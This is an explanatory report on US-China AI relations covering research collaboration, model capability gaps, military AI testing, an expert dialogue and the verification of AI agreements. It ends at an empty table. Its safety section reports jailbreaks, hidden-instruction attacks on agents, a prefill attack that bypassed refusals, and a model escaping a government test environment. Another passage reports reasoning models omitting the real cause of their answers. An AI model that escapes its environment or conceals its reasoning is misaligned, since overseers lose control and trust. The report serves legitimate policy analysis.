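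The American-Chinese collaboration score fell between 2000 and 2021 even as the number of joint papers rose, and the score for citations fell too. Restrictions therefore cannot explain the whole separation, although the data stop before the chip controls. Politics may not explain it either, because scores also fell between Europe's most productive countries, whose governments were not trying to separate their scientists.

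Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan did the opposite. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both. A Chinese researcher who loses an American co-author may still work with someone in Paris or Tokyo who has American colleagues, so knowledge can still travel between China and the United States.

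Some of the separation comes from Beijing. China's five-year plan for 2016 to 2020 had a separate programme for international scientific cooperation, and the two plans since have had none. The Quincy Institute brief that points this out cautions that cooperation may still matter to Chinese leaders.

In March 2026 the organisers of the NeurIPS conference mistakenly published a handbook that seemed to bar every institution on a broad American sanctions list, including several Chinese AI companies. They reversed the rule after four days, blaming a misunderstanding with their lawyers, but by then Chinese scientific bodies had withdrawn travel funding and called for a boycott, The Wire China reported. The China Association for Science and Technology kept to its decision not to count papers at the 2026 conference as academic achievements. A Chinese scientist who had helped run earlier conferences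 said many colleagues would stay away for fear of seeming "politically incorrect" at home. The American side stood to lose a good deal, because China had presented more papers than the United States at the 2025 conference.

### Who lost output

The China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against Chinese economic espionage, ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Many of its cases instead concerned researchers who had failed to disclose Chinese positions or income while receiving federal grants. The Initiative made joint projects harder to fund and riskier to join. In a 2021 survey of researchers at leading American universities, 16 per cent of the scientists who had recently worked with China had ended or suspended a collaboration early or unexpectedly. The most common reason was that they wanted to distance themselves from China because of the Initiative.

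Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, measured what this did to Chinese researchers. They compared 23,662 who were in the top tenth for reliance on American co-authors and had no European ones with 17,858 who were in the top tenth for reliance on Europeans and had no American ones. They measured reliance as the average American or European share of authors on a researcher's papers from 2008 to 2012, weighted by citations. For example, if a researcher had one paper with 30 citations and half its authors in the United States, and another with 10 citations and no American authors, their reliance on Americans would be 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.375.

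The economists then used a method called difference-in-differences. They calculated how each group's output changed after 2018 and subtracted the European-linked group's change from the American-linked group's. This cancels out anything that affected both groups equally, such as growing Chinese research budgets. The result is an estimate of the effect of all the American restrictions that began in 2018, not only of the Initiative.

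In *Building a Wall Around Science* (2024), Flynn, Glennon and colleagues used the same method on a wider set of questions. They drew on scientists' online CVs and publication records, treated 2016 as the start of the tension, and inferred Chinese descent from names.

| Who was affected | Compared with | Estimated change | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese researchers who relied on American co-authors | Those who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations, about 9% fewer papers in top journals | Aghion and colleagues |
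| Researchers in China who mostly built on American papers | Those who mostly built on British papers | No significant change in number of papers | Flynn and colleagues |
| Scientists of Chinese descent in the United States | Other scientists in the United States | 2–6% fewer papers, and a 7% higher rate of giving up publishing | Flynn and colleagues |
| Graduate students of Chinese descent | Other graduate students | 15% less likely to enter an American PhD programme, 4% less likely to stay after one | Flynn and colleagues |

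The two results for researchers in China are more compatible than they seem. Aghion and colleagues also found only a small drop in the number of papers, and most of the damage was to quality. They studied people who had lost American partners, whereas Flynn and colleagues studied people who had mainly read American work, which anyone can still read. The Chinese researchers who lost American partners found new co-authors in other countries, but with weaker publication records. Losing one American from a team of four did a researcher about as much harm as losing the whole paper, which suggests that the Americans were hard to replace.

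From these results, Aghion and colleagues roughly estimate that, without the restrictions, scientists across the whole of China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021 instead of 60,000. The loss across all Chinese papers was only about 4 per cent, and China's output in top journals kept rising throughout.

These are good studies, but they provide little evidence about AI in particular. Computer science was one of 16 fields that Aghion and colleagues covered, and their data end in 2021. They discuss a similar study by Li and Wang that found a considerably smaller effect. The pandemic also fell in the middle of the period, and the method removes its influence only if it disrupted American and European partnerships equally.

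The small percentages understate how much the American losses matter for AI, because American laboratories recruit so many people from China. Students who stayed away from the United States often went to other English-speaking countries. Even students of Chinese descent who did not come from China became less likely to enrol, which suggests that hostility as well as visa rules put them off. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University were now very hard to find.

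Flynn and colleagues also used citations to test how knowledge moves between the two countries. After 2016, the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by 4 to 7 per cent, and the share that went to recent American papers fell by 10 to 12 per cent. Americans cited Chinese papers as much as before. This is the reverse of the imbalance that Simon and Wagner fear. But citations measure only the use of published work, not early, informal knowledge of it.

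### The gap between American and Chinese models

In December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated how long open models take to match the best proprietary models' earlier scores. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. When Moonshot introduced it in October, it had already scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026).

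Other estimates from 2026 are mostly larger. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), put the same model about eight months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Barry put the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on cyber.

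The choice of test explains part of this spread. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 91 per cent on a public test of graduate-level science questions, level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, it scored 42 per cent, compared with 61 for Opus 4.8 and 78 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. The science test may also be too easy to separate good models from better ones. Either way, relying on public tests can make the gap look smaller than it is.

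It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, and open models are about 4.4 months behind, so closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). But the length for open models doubles every 3.9 months, so on this measure they are catching up. The Council on Foreign Relations thought in the spring that the gap might be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up work on their next models.

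All these figures are far below the 12 to 24 month lead that Anthropic wants. Supporters of chip controls can reply that the gap would be even smaller without them, and that companies got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting them abroad. Both points may be true. A gap of a few months could mean that the controls work badly, or that they are only just holding back a very strong competitor.

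Research limits are even harder to assess. Economists could compare Chinese scientists who had American partners with those who did not, but there is no such comparison for models, because every leading Chinese developer works under the same chip rules and can read the same American papers. American companies, which face no chip controls, offer an imperfect comparison. On the day Raschka put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Chips alone are clearly not enough to put a developer near the frontier. But the strongest American companies keep their best models closed, so Amazon's model is not the best that unrestricted chips can produce.

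The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) explains the small gap differently. In a November report, it concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, the gap is very weak evidence about the effects of research ties, because this kind of extraction, called distillation, doesn't require joint research. It would also mean that Chinese companies depend on American models to stay close.

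Research limits have probably done little to slow China's leading AI companies, though this is an inference from other fields and not a measurement. The limits mainly affected Chinese scientists with close American ties, and Chinese science as a whole kept growing. A ban as broad as Hawley's could do more than the limits imposed so far.

### How safe the Chinese models are

In CAISI's best-known evaluation, from 2025, a common jailbreak worked far more often on a DeepSeek model than on American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the evaluation to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", according to NIST's announcement. CAISI is part of the department Lutnick runs, which is some reason for caution. But its later results are more favourable to one Chinese company, which makes the unfavourable ones easier to believe.

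In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released the month before. The testers wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and tried each with and without the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The model refused most of them either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. The testers also tried to hijack the model while it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in emails, documents and calendar entries. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. The model withstood attacks designed for it better than other open models did, though not as well as closed American ones.

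Elsewhere its safeguards were weak. The model never refused to build working attacks on a component of the Chrome browser. These tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and security researchers do similar work to find flaws before criminals do, so a model that refused them all would be less useful to those researchers. The model also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models, though less often than other Chinese ones.

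The comparison with American models is not quite equivalent, because CAISI tested those with the filters their companies add, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. This is the right way to test what a criminal could do with each model, but a poor way to test how carefully each company trains its models. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so good training protects the public less when a company publishes the weights.

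An August 2026 article in Just Security, which calls for action to "degrade" Chinese developers, describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak". This description fits DeepSeek better than it fits Z.ai. It also fits Moonshot's Kimi K3, which British and American testing bodies examined together in July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive cyber tasks in the tests. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so it could probably break into a small, badly defended business.

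Kimi K3 also broke out of a British government testing environment, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had done similar things, so American developers evidently have the same problem and could not have taught Chinese developers to avoid it.

Three months later, Moonshot deliberately limited the cyberattack abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, as China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported. According to The Next Web, it did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one was still much more capable of attacks than the model it replaced, though less dangerous than it would have been without the change.

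Removing material has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because no jailbreak can extract what the model never learned. The refusals of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro were easy to bypass. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested the model for FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. It complied with only 0.3 per cent of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4 per cent when the researchers wrote the opening of its answer. A language model continues the text it is given, so it tends to keep helping once an answer has begun that way.

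Moonshot's change, Z.ai's better results and the growth of safety research in China suggest that Chinese companies can improve safety without joint research. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that surveys Chinese work on AI safety, found that the country's output of papers on the safety of frontier models more than doubled in the year to May 2025. Restrictions did not prevent any of this. Closer contact might still have helped Moonshot discover the weakness in its refusals before it released the weights. Nobody has compared Chinese developers who have American contacts with those who do not, so the effect of restrictions on safety is unknown.

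The tests give some idea of what each side can see without close ties. American officials learned a great deal about GLM-5.2 by downloading it without needing anyone's permission, but only after Z.ai had released the model to everyone. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their weights, American testers would be able to learn much less.

### What two older restrictions did

The US government has cut scientific ties with China before, and the effects of those cuts have had longer to appear. In the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories began working with their Chinese counterparts on subjects such as guarding and tracking nuclear material. In 1998 they demonstrated equipment for this in Beijing. The Cox report, named after the congressman who led the congressional inquiry, ended these exchanges in May 1999.

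American intelligence agencies made their own assessment of the spying allegations that year and concluded that espionage had probably sped up China's weapons work, but that China had also learned from published research, conferences, meetings with foreign scientists and its own experiments. They could not determine how much each source had contributed. Officials who try to explain China's progress in AI face the same difficulty.

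Work on protecting civilian nuclear material resumed in the mid-2000s through China's civilian atomic energy agency, and a joint training centre opened in Beijing in 2016, but the weapons laboratories never regained their earlier contact. It is hard to say whether this made Chinese warheads less safe, because China reveals very little about how it protects them. Washington had already declined to share its more complex locks with China, as Ding found, so ending the exchanges removed a chance to cooperate on locks, not an existing programme. The clearest loss was contact between specialists, few of whom would know their counterparts if the two governments now wanted to discuss an accident with a warhead.

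The other case is the Wolf Amendment, which Congress has renewed every year since 2011. It bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless the agency certifies to Congress that the work carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. Its sponsor, the Virginia Republican Frank Wolf, wanted to protect American technology and objected to China's human rights record.

The amendment did not stop China's space programme. China finished its own space station in 2022 and brought back the first samples from the far side of the Moon in 2024. Beijing had been planning a station since 1992, before the ban, though some critics say the ban drove China to build it. The ban also discouraged contact that it did not forbid. In 2013 a NASA research centre turned Chinese scientists away from a conference on distant planets, and several American astronomers withdrew in protest. Wolf said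 the law covered only bilateral meetings and did not require this, and NASA let the Chinese scientists apply again. The organisers of NeurIPS made much the same mistake in 2026.

The US military, which the amendment does not cover, kept sending collision warnings to Chinese satellite operators. In 2021, after a Chinese spacecraft reached Mars, NASA obtained its orbital data from China to check for possible collisions with American spacecraft there. But these exchanges sometimes worked badly. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge satellites belonging to the American company SpaceX. The US government replied that it had seen no significant risk of a collision, and that China had not used the available contacts to raise the matter.

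For years, warnings of possible satellite collisions went mostly from NASA to the Chinese space agency. NASA would say that it was moving its satellite and ask the Chinese agency to hold its own still. In October 2025 the Chinese agency did the same for NASA. Alvin Drew, who directs NASA's work on keeping space usable, said this was the first time.

A narrow exchange about safety can therefore survive a ban on most other cooperation, although China took 14 years to send such a warning first. But satellites are an unusually easy subject, because both countries can track each other's from the ground and a warning reveals very little. An AI company that reports an agent's escape may have to reveal what an unreleased model can do.

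## Explainability and testing as a common interest, above all in military AI

Rival armed forces can want the same things from AI engineers without trusting each other. Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol drone meet over the South China Sea, and the Chinese drone mistakes a flare for a missile and opens fire. Neither navy wanted this, but the Chinese navy now has to explain an attack that nobody ordered, while American officers decide whether to shoot back.

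Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, traces such crises to three types of technical failure: errors that engineers can identify, errors that they cannot, and distortion of a signal by natural causes. In each case, the other country sees only what the weapon did. Armed forces also have reasons unrelated to a rival for avoiding failures. An unpredictable weapon may kill their own troops, and a commander who distrusts it may not use it. It is less clear that they will accept slow testing to get a reliable one.

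### Testing a system that learned its task

Verification and validation are harder for a system that learned its task from examples than for ordinary software. With ordinary software, engineers can specify each rule, such as "climb if the altitude falls below 50 metres", and check the code against it. But nobody can define a warship in pixels, so for a navy drone that has to pick out warships, engineers specify results instead. They set an acceptable error rate, the waters and weather in which it must hold, and a few things the drone must never do, such as leave its patrol area.

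They then collect test pictures that were not used to train the system, and someone labels each one correctly. The pictures have to resemble what the drone will meet in service. If the training set and the test set both include pictures of the same ship taken on the same day, the system can score well by memorizing that ship.

Simulation lets the engineers try thousands of situations that would be rare, expensive or dangerous at sea, such as a warship hiding among fishing boats at dusk. But a simulator contains only what its designers thought to include. Field trials put the real drone over real water, where its future operators control it while other people play an enemy who jams its signals. These tests are the most convincing, but they cost so much that the navy can run only a few. Once the drone is in service, engineers record its decisions, compare them with what was there and test it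 again when something changes.

The process can go wrong from the start, with the specification, because no specification is complete. If the navy forgets to specify how the drone should treat a hospital ship, the drone can pass every test and still do something terrible when it encounters one. Conditions in service may also differ from those in the tests. Nurkin and Konaev (2022), in *Eye to eye in AI*, use the term "brittleness" to mean that a system that performs well in stable simulations can fail when its inputs change or the situation is new.

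Retraining the drone to recognise a new frigate changes many of the same weights that it uses to recognise ferries, so it may get worse at recognising ferries. Test results from before the update are then only indirect evidence about the new version.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the navy wants to show that the drone misidentifies fewer than one ship in 10,000. At a rate of one in 10,000, a fleet that identifies 10,000 ships a day would still make about one mistake a day.

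If the chance of a mistake in each trial is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. With any higher error rate, the navy would have seen at least one mistake more than 95 times in 100, so it can rule out those rates with 95 per cent confidence. The calculation is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

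For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 300 trials without a mistake, the navy can say only that the error rate is probably below 1 in 100. To show that it is probably below 1 in 10,000, the navy needs about 30,000 trials without a mistake, which would take more than four years at 20 a day. If the drone makes a single mistake, the navy needs about 47,000 trials in all.

The trials also have to be independent. If the navy takes 100 pictures of each of 300 ships, the 30,000 pictures may provide little more evidence than 300 independent trials.

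The result holds only for the conditions of the test. Suppose all 30,000 trials take place in clear weather, and one real sighting in ten happens in fog. The drone could fail every time in fog and still have a perfect test record. It would get at least one real sighting in ten wrong, a thousand times the rate the navy thought it had ruled out. An enemy makes this worse by choosing the conditions, for example by painting every ship's deck with a pattern that has fooled the drone once.

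### What explanations add

Explainability could show some of what trials cannot. If engineers learn that the drone recognises warships by their wakes, they know without another test flight that it will probably miss a warship at anchor.

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts wrote for the dialogue with Tsinghua University, requires an explanation to make sense to the user and to reflect how the system produced its output. Language models are much better at giving explanations that make sense than ones that reflect how they produced their output.

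Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions, then looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39 per cent. An officer reading either model's reasoning would often have seen a plausible account that left out the real cause of the answer.

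Researchers can look inside the model instead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of components estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school, rather than the process they had traced. Their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

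These methods can find a particular fault, and engineers can check the finding by disabling the part they suspect, as the HydraHead researchers did in 2026 with attention heads. But finding one fault does not show there are no others. Much of this research concerns language models, and its results may not apply to the image-recognition software in a drone. An operator with a few seconds to decide has no time to study an explanation, so explanations are probably more useful in the laboratory and after an accident than in combat.

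### American policy on autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department has had a policy on these problems since 2012. Ashton Carter, then its deputy secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons that November, and the department last updated it in January 2023, according to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026). Weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and before fielding. The department's directive also has a section on verification, validation and testing, which requires developers to retest software after changing it.

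The 2012 version defined an "unintended engagement" as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted its list of causes at the time, which included jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". These are the conditions a test programme is most likely to miss.

The policy covers AI itself in less detail and has no specific testing protocols for it, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Yearly reviews make sense for a technology that changes this fast, but they also give each administration more chances to relax the rules. NOTUS reports that some congressional Democrats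 fear the Trump administration wants to do so.

Their fear has some basis. In the same month, Trump told the armed forces and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed it in October, and by early December its planners had a list of near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A programme that needs four years of trials will be hard to defend against deadlines of a few months, even though none of these changes abolishes testing.

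The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would write requirements for the review and verification of autonomous weapons into law. A defense secretary could then not remove those requirements with a new directive. The bill also covers "maximizing autonomy", so even its sponsors do not treat testing as a reason to have fewer such weapons.

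### What Chinese military writers worry about

The best evidence on Chinese views is *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study for which Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI published from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discuss obstacles to developing or using the technology. People in the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, and engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote another 16.

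Many of the authors did not trust the systems they were writing about. Some called poor explainability one of the main bottlenecks in AI, and others warned against using opaque algorithms in nuclear command or early warning. They worried that unreliable weapons might hit their own forces, kill civilians or make war between great powers more likely.

The engineers with the drone would recognize their complaints about testing. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data, and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of real fighting. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that the armed forces still kept some data on paper. Several authors noted that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible scenario, and that trials are expensive and can be dangerous. They also complained that the PLA lacked testing standards. Some wanted manufacturers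 to test each component thoroughly before combining it with others, since a drone that works alone may still fail in a swarm.

These authors do not speak for the PLA, and some may not know about its latest weapons. Censorship could have removed the sharpest criticism. But they wrote in Chinese for other specialists, so they had little reason to fake doubts for an American audience. Most of them still wanted China to build the weapons, because they saw a chance to catch up with the United States or overtake it. The articles are too old to show what officers think of the DeepSeek models the PLA has begun to acquire.

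Experts' concern does not necessarily make a government cautious. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* summarises an article in which Bresnick observes that Chinese forces have taken more risks at sea, in the air and in space under Xi Jinping, and that Beijing has been reluctant to work with Washington to manage military crises.

Similar worries appear in more recent Chinese writing, though this comes from university scholars. Qi Haotian of Peking University, in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), warns that opaque algorithms and unreliable data may lead people to misjudge a situation. Qi also doubts that recognising a common risk is enough to stop the two countries from reacting to each other's deployments. In the paper with Sisson, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University adds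 that in many systems, the human nominally in control only gives formal approval and has little real opportunity to intervene.

Both countries therefore have specialists who want explainable and well-tested weapons for their own reasons. The evidence that their leaders would accept a delay to get such weapons is much weaker, and recent American orders suggest that US leaders would not.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

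Some of these specialists meet in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which had reached its 14th round by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. China Focus reports that two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for it, so it does not depend on either government's budget. In July 2026, an American participant said in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* that the two countries both worry about what AI could do to their security, including the danger of "sleepwalking" into a conflict.

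Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* recounts that by April 2024 participants in the dialogue had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed human control over nuclear use that November. The order of events suggests, but does not prove, that the dialogue helped.

The participants also found that they needed to understand each other's terms. They decided that each team would write its own glossary, so that neither had to accept the other's definitions. The American team published its first version in August 2024, and the Chinese team published CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).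 Both teams added material to their glossaries on 20 January 2026.

The term "loss of control" shows why this is useful. The American glossary defines it as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) reports that Chinese literature has no established definition. Chinese writers generally treat it as the opposite of control, so its meaning depends on where they set the threshold for control.

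Suppose a drone loses its radio link and flies home by itself, as its programmers intended. Under the American definition, this could count as a loss of control because nobody can direct the drone during the flight. A Chinese officer who thinks of control as staying within programmed limits would say nothing had gone wrong. If the two governments had promised to report every loss of control, the Americans might suspect a cover-up when the Chinese had only defined the term differently. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told China Daily that the exercise was partly about learning why the two sides define things differently.

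Americans do not always agree on definitions among themselves either. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the use of competing definitions of "autonomous weapons" by different groups. A glossary by unofficial experts cannot fix that, because the American team says official policy takes precedence over its definitions.

### What the two sides could exchange

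Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who has led the American team, lists several possible exchanges in his paper with Sisson. The two countries could compare their principles for testing military AI and how they document the process, but not their code. They could also agree on categories of failure and notify each other of exercises with drone swarms.

The navy's drone shows why these exchanges have to cover test methods but not results. The Americans can tell the Chinese how they choose the number of trials, because the formula is already in statistics textbooks. But revealing that the drone fails in fog would tell a possible enemy when to attack.

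| Subject | What the countries could share | What they would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Definitions of autonomy, failure and loss of control | The exact conditions in which a weapon may fire |
| Testing | Principles, procedures, ways to calculate the number of trials | Code, test pictures and results |
| Failures | Categories of failure and a blank report form | The known weaknesses of weapons in service |

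Some proposals don't fit neatly in either column. Kahl suggests that after an exercise each side should tell the other what it learned about safety. But a useful lesson will often reveal a weakness in the side that shares it. The countries could probably exchange lessons about procedures, such as how far apart two swarms should fly, more easily than lessons about sensors.

Qi proposes a minimal report form for AI-related incidents. It would cover the time window, the affected sector, how confident the sender is about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing and the steps taken to contain the problem. The form would be used to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real and whether it is spreading, leaving the question of blame until later. An officer could complete most of it without describing how the weapon works.

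Qi also thinks the two countries might one day share some testing and validation practices, within narrow limits. Sun is more cautious, and advises them to build on principles they already accept instead of rushing into technical cooperation between their armed forces. Part of the difficulty, Kahl explains, is that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, so an agreement may require a degree of openness that both sides see as an invitation to spy.

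### Whether better testing helps a rival fight

Imbrie and Kania objected that safety research may help a competitor field weapons sooner. Bresnick's findings strengthen this objection. The Chinese experts Bresnick cites count weak testing and poor standards among the most serious obstacles to the systems they want the PLA to have. American help with testing could remove one of those obstacles.

But the PLA might field the weapons without good tests. Imbrie and Kania also worried that military powers would rush unsafe or untested systems into service to gain an advantage. Some of the accidents that the Chinese authors fear would involve American forces, because American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast and their crews would be among the first to encounter a badly tested drone.

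The argument depends on which errors the help would prevent. Unreliability in Chinese weapons saves American lives if it makes a missile miss an American destroyer during a war, but it may start a war if it makes a drone fire on an American patrol aircraft in peacetime. The United States therefore has good reason to help China prevent false alarms and little reason to help its weapons hit their targets. Kahl's list includes a measure against false alarms, a mutual pledge that no weapon will fire without a human's approval in routine peacetime encounters.

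Engineers cannot always separate safety testing from work that improves a weapon. Testing how often a drone mistakes a fishing boat for a warship requires much the same pictures and software as testing how often it overlooks a warship. A drone that raises fewer false alarms without missing more targets is also a better weapon, and its commanders may use it more.

This is a good argument against lending engineers or sharing test data, but a weak one against comparing principles. The Pentagon's directive is public, so Chinese officers can already read what it requires. The Chinese authors complain that combat data is scarce and trials are expensive, and Kahl's list would not give them data or money.

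## Whether rivals can check each other's compliance

If two rival governments agreed to limit AI development, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its promise. Two navies can compare their principles for testing drones without such evidence, because neither has promised anything. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the signatories thought these tools were not yet available. They were mostly right, although some verification methods are decades old and engineers tested several new ones in 2026.

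### What inspectors would have to confirm

Suppose the two countries limit the compute for any single training run and ban training data about making viruses deadlier. A Chinese company declares that it has 10,000 AI chips, that it used them for 100 days to train one model, and that the run obeyed both rules. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that, to check such a declaration, it helps to know where the chips are, how the company uses them and what the finished model can do.

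*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four checks. Inspectors must confirm that the company did the training it describes, that this training obeyed the rules, that the chips did no other large job, and that the company has no second data centre. A company that wants to cheat will do so wherever the checks are weakest, so if one check is poor, the other three are of little use.

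Most plans focus on chips, as export controls do. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider data and algorithms much harder to control. An agreement also has to specify which chips it covers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) includes specialised AI chips and leaves out the graphics cards in gaming computers, but Harack and colleagues warn that the most powerful of these cards are nearly as capable as the specialised chips.

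### Inspectors, satellites and employees

In the simplest method, which nuclear inspectors already use, a government declares what it has, and inspectors visit to count it and leave seals and cameras that show whether anyone has tampered with it. AI inspectors could do the same with chips, comparing serial numbers with the manufacturer's sales records. Even a false declaration is useful, because it is a specific claim that other evidence may contradict.

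It is much harder to show that something does not exist, such as a second data centre. Satellites can help, since a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips uses roughly as much electricity as 10,000 American homes and needs a lot of cooling equipment. Governments can collect this evidence without the other side's permission. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are calculating, and a government that learns of a violation from a spy may not want to say how it knows.

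Employees know more, and a large violation might require many of them to keep quiet. By Baker and colleagues' count, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to meet inspectors in a building the inspectors control, so that the employer cannot tell who reported something. Governments could start these meetings sooner than any check that depends on new hardware. The meetings would probably work less well in China than in the United States, because an engineer in China who exposed a violation the state supported would be taking an enormous risk. AI may also reduce the number of people a project needs, which would leave fewer who could report a violation.

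### Proof without handing over the model

A company will not give a rival's inspectors its model or its training data. Cryptography partly solves this problem. A program can turn any file into a short string of characters called a hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work out the file from the hash. The Chinese company could give inspectors the hash of its training data when training starts. If inspectors ask for the data a year later, the company has to produce the same file.

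The hash proves that the company has not changed the file, but not that it trained the model on that file. To check this, inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and see whether they get about the same results. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fake results it never computed, so inspectors would need further tests.

They would also need somewhere to do this, and Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both governments build and guard. The company would bring its secret data and the inspectors their secret tests, and only an agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave the building. The same facility could test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities. Part of the idea already works between friendly parties, since the British government's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic.

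Inspectors can catch large violations by checking a random sample of a company's records. If the company has lied about one record in 1,000, inspectors who check 3,200 at random have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one lie, whether the company keeps a million records or a billion. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, use this calculation to show that checking a large data centre could be practical. But inspectors are likely to miss small violations this way. If the company has lied about only one record in 100,000, they have a 3 per cent chance of finding a lie with the same number of checks.

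### How much compute a training run used

The total for the Chinese company's run depends on the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that. There are 8,640,000 seconds in 100 days, so the total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others as the company declared them.

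| Input | Declared | How inspectors could confirm it | Possible true value | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
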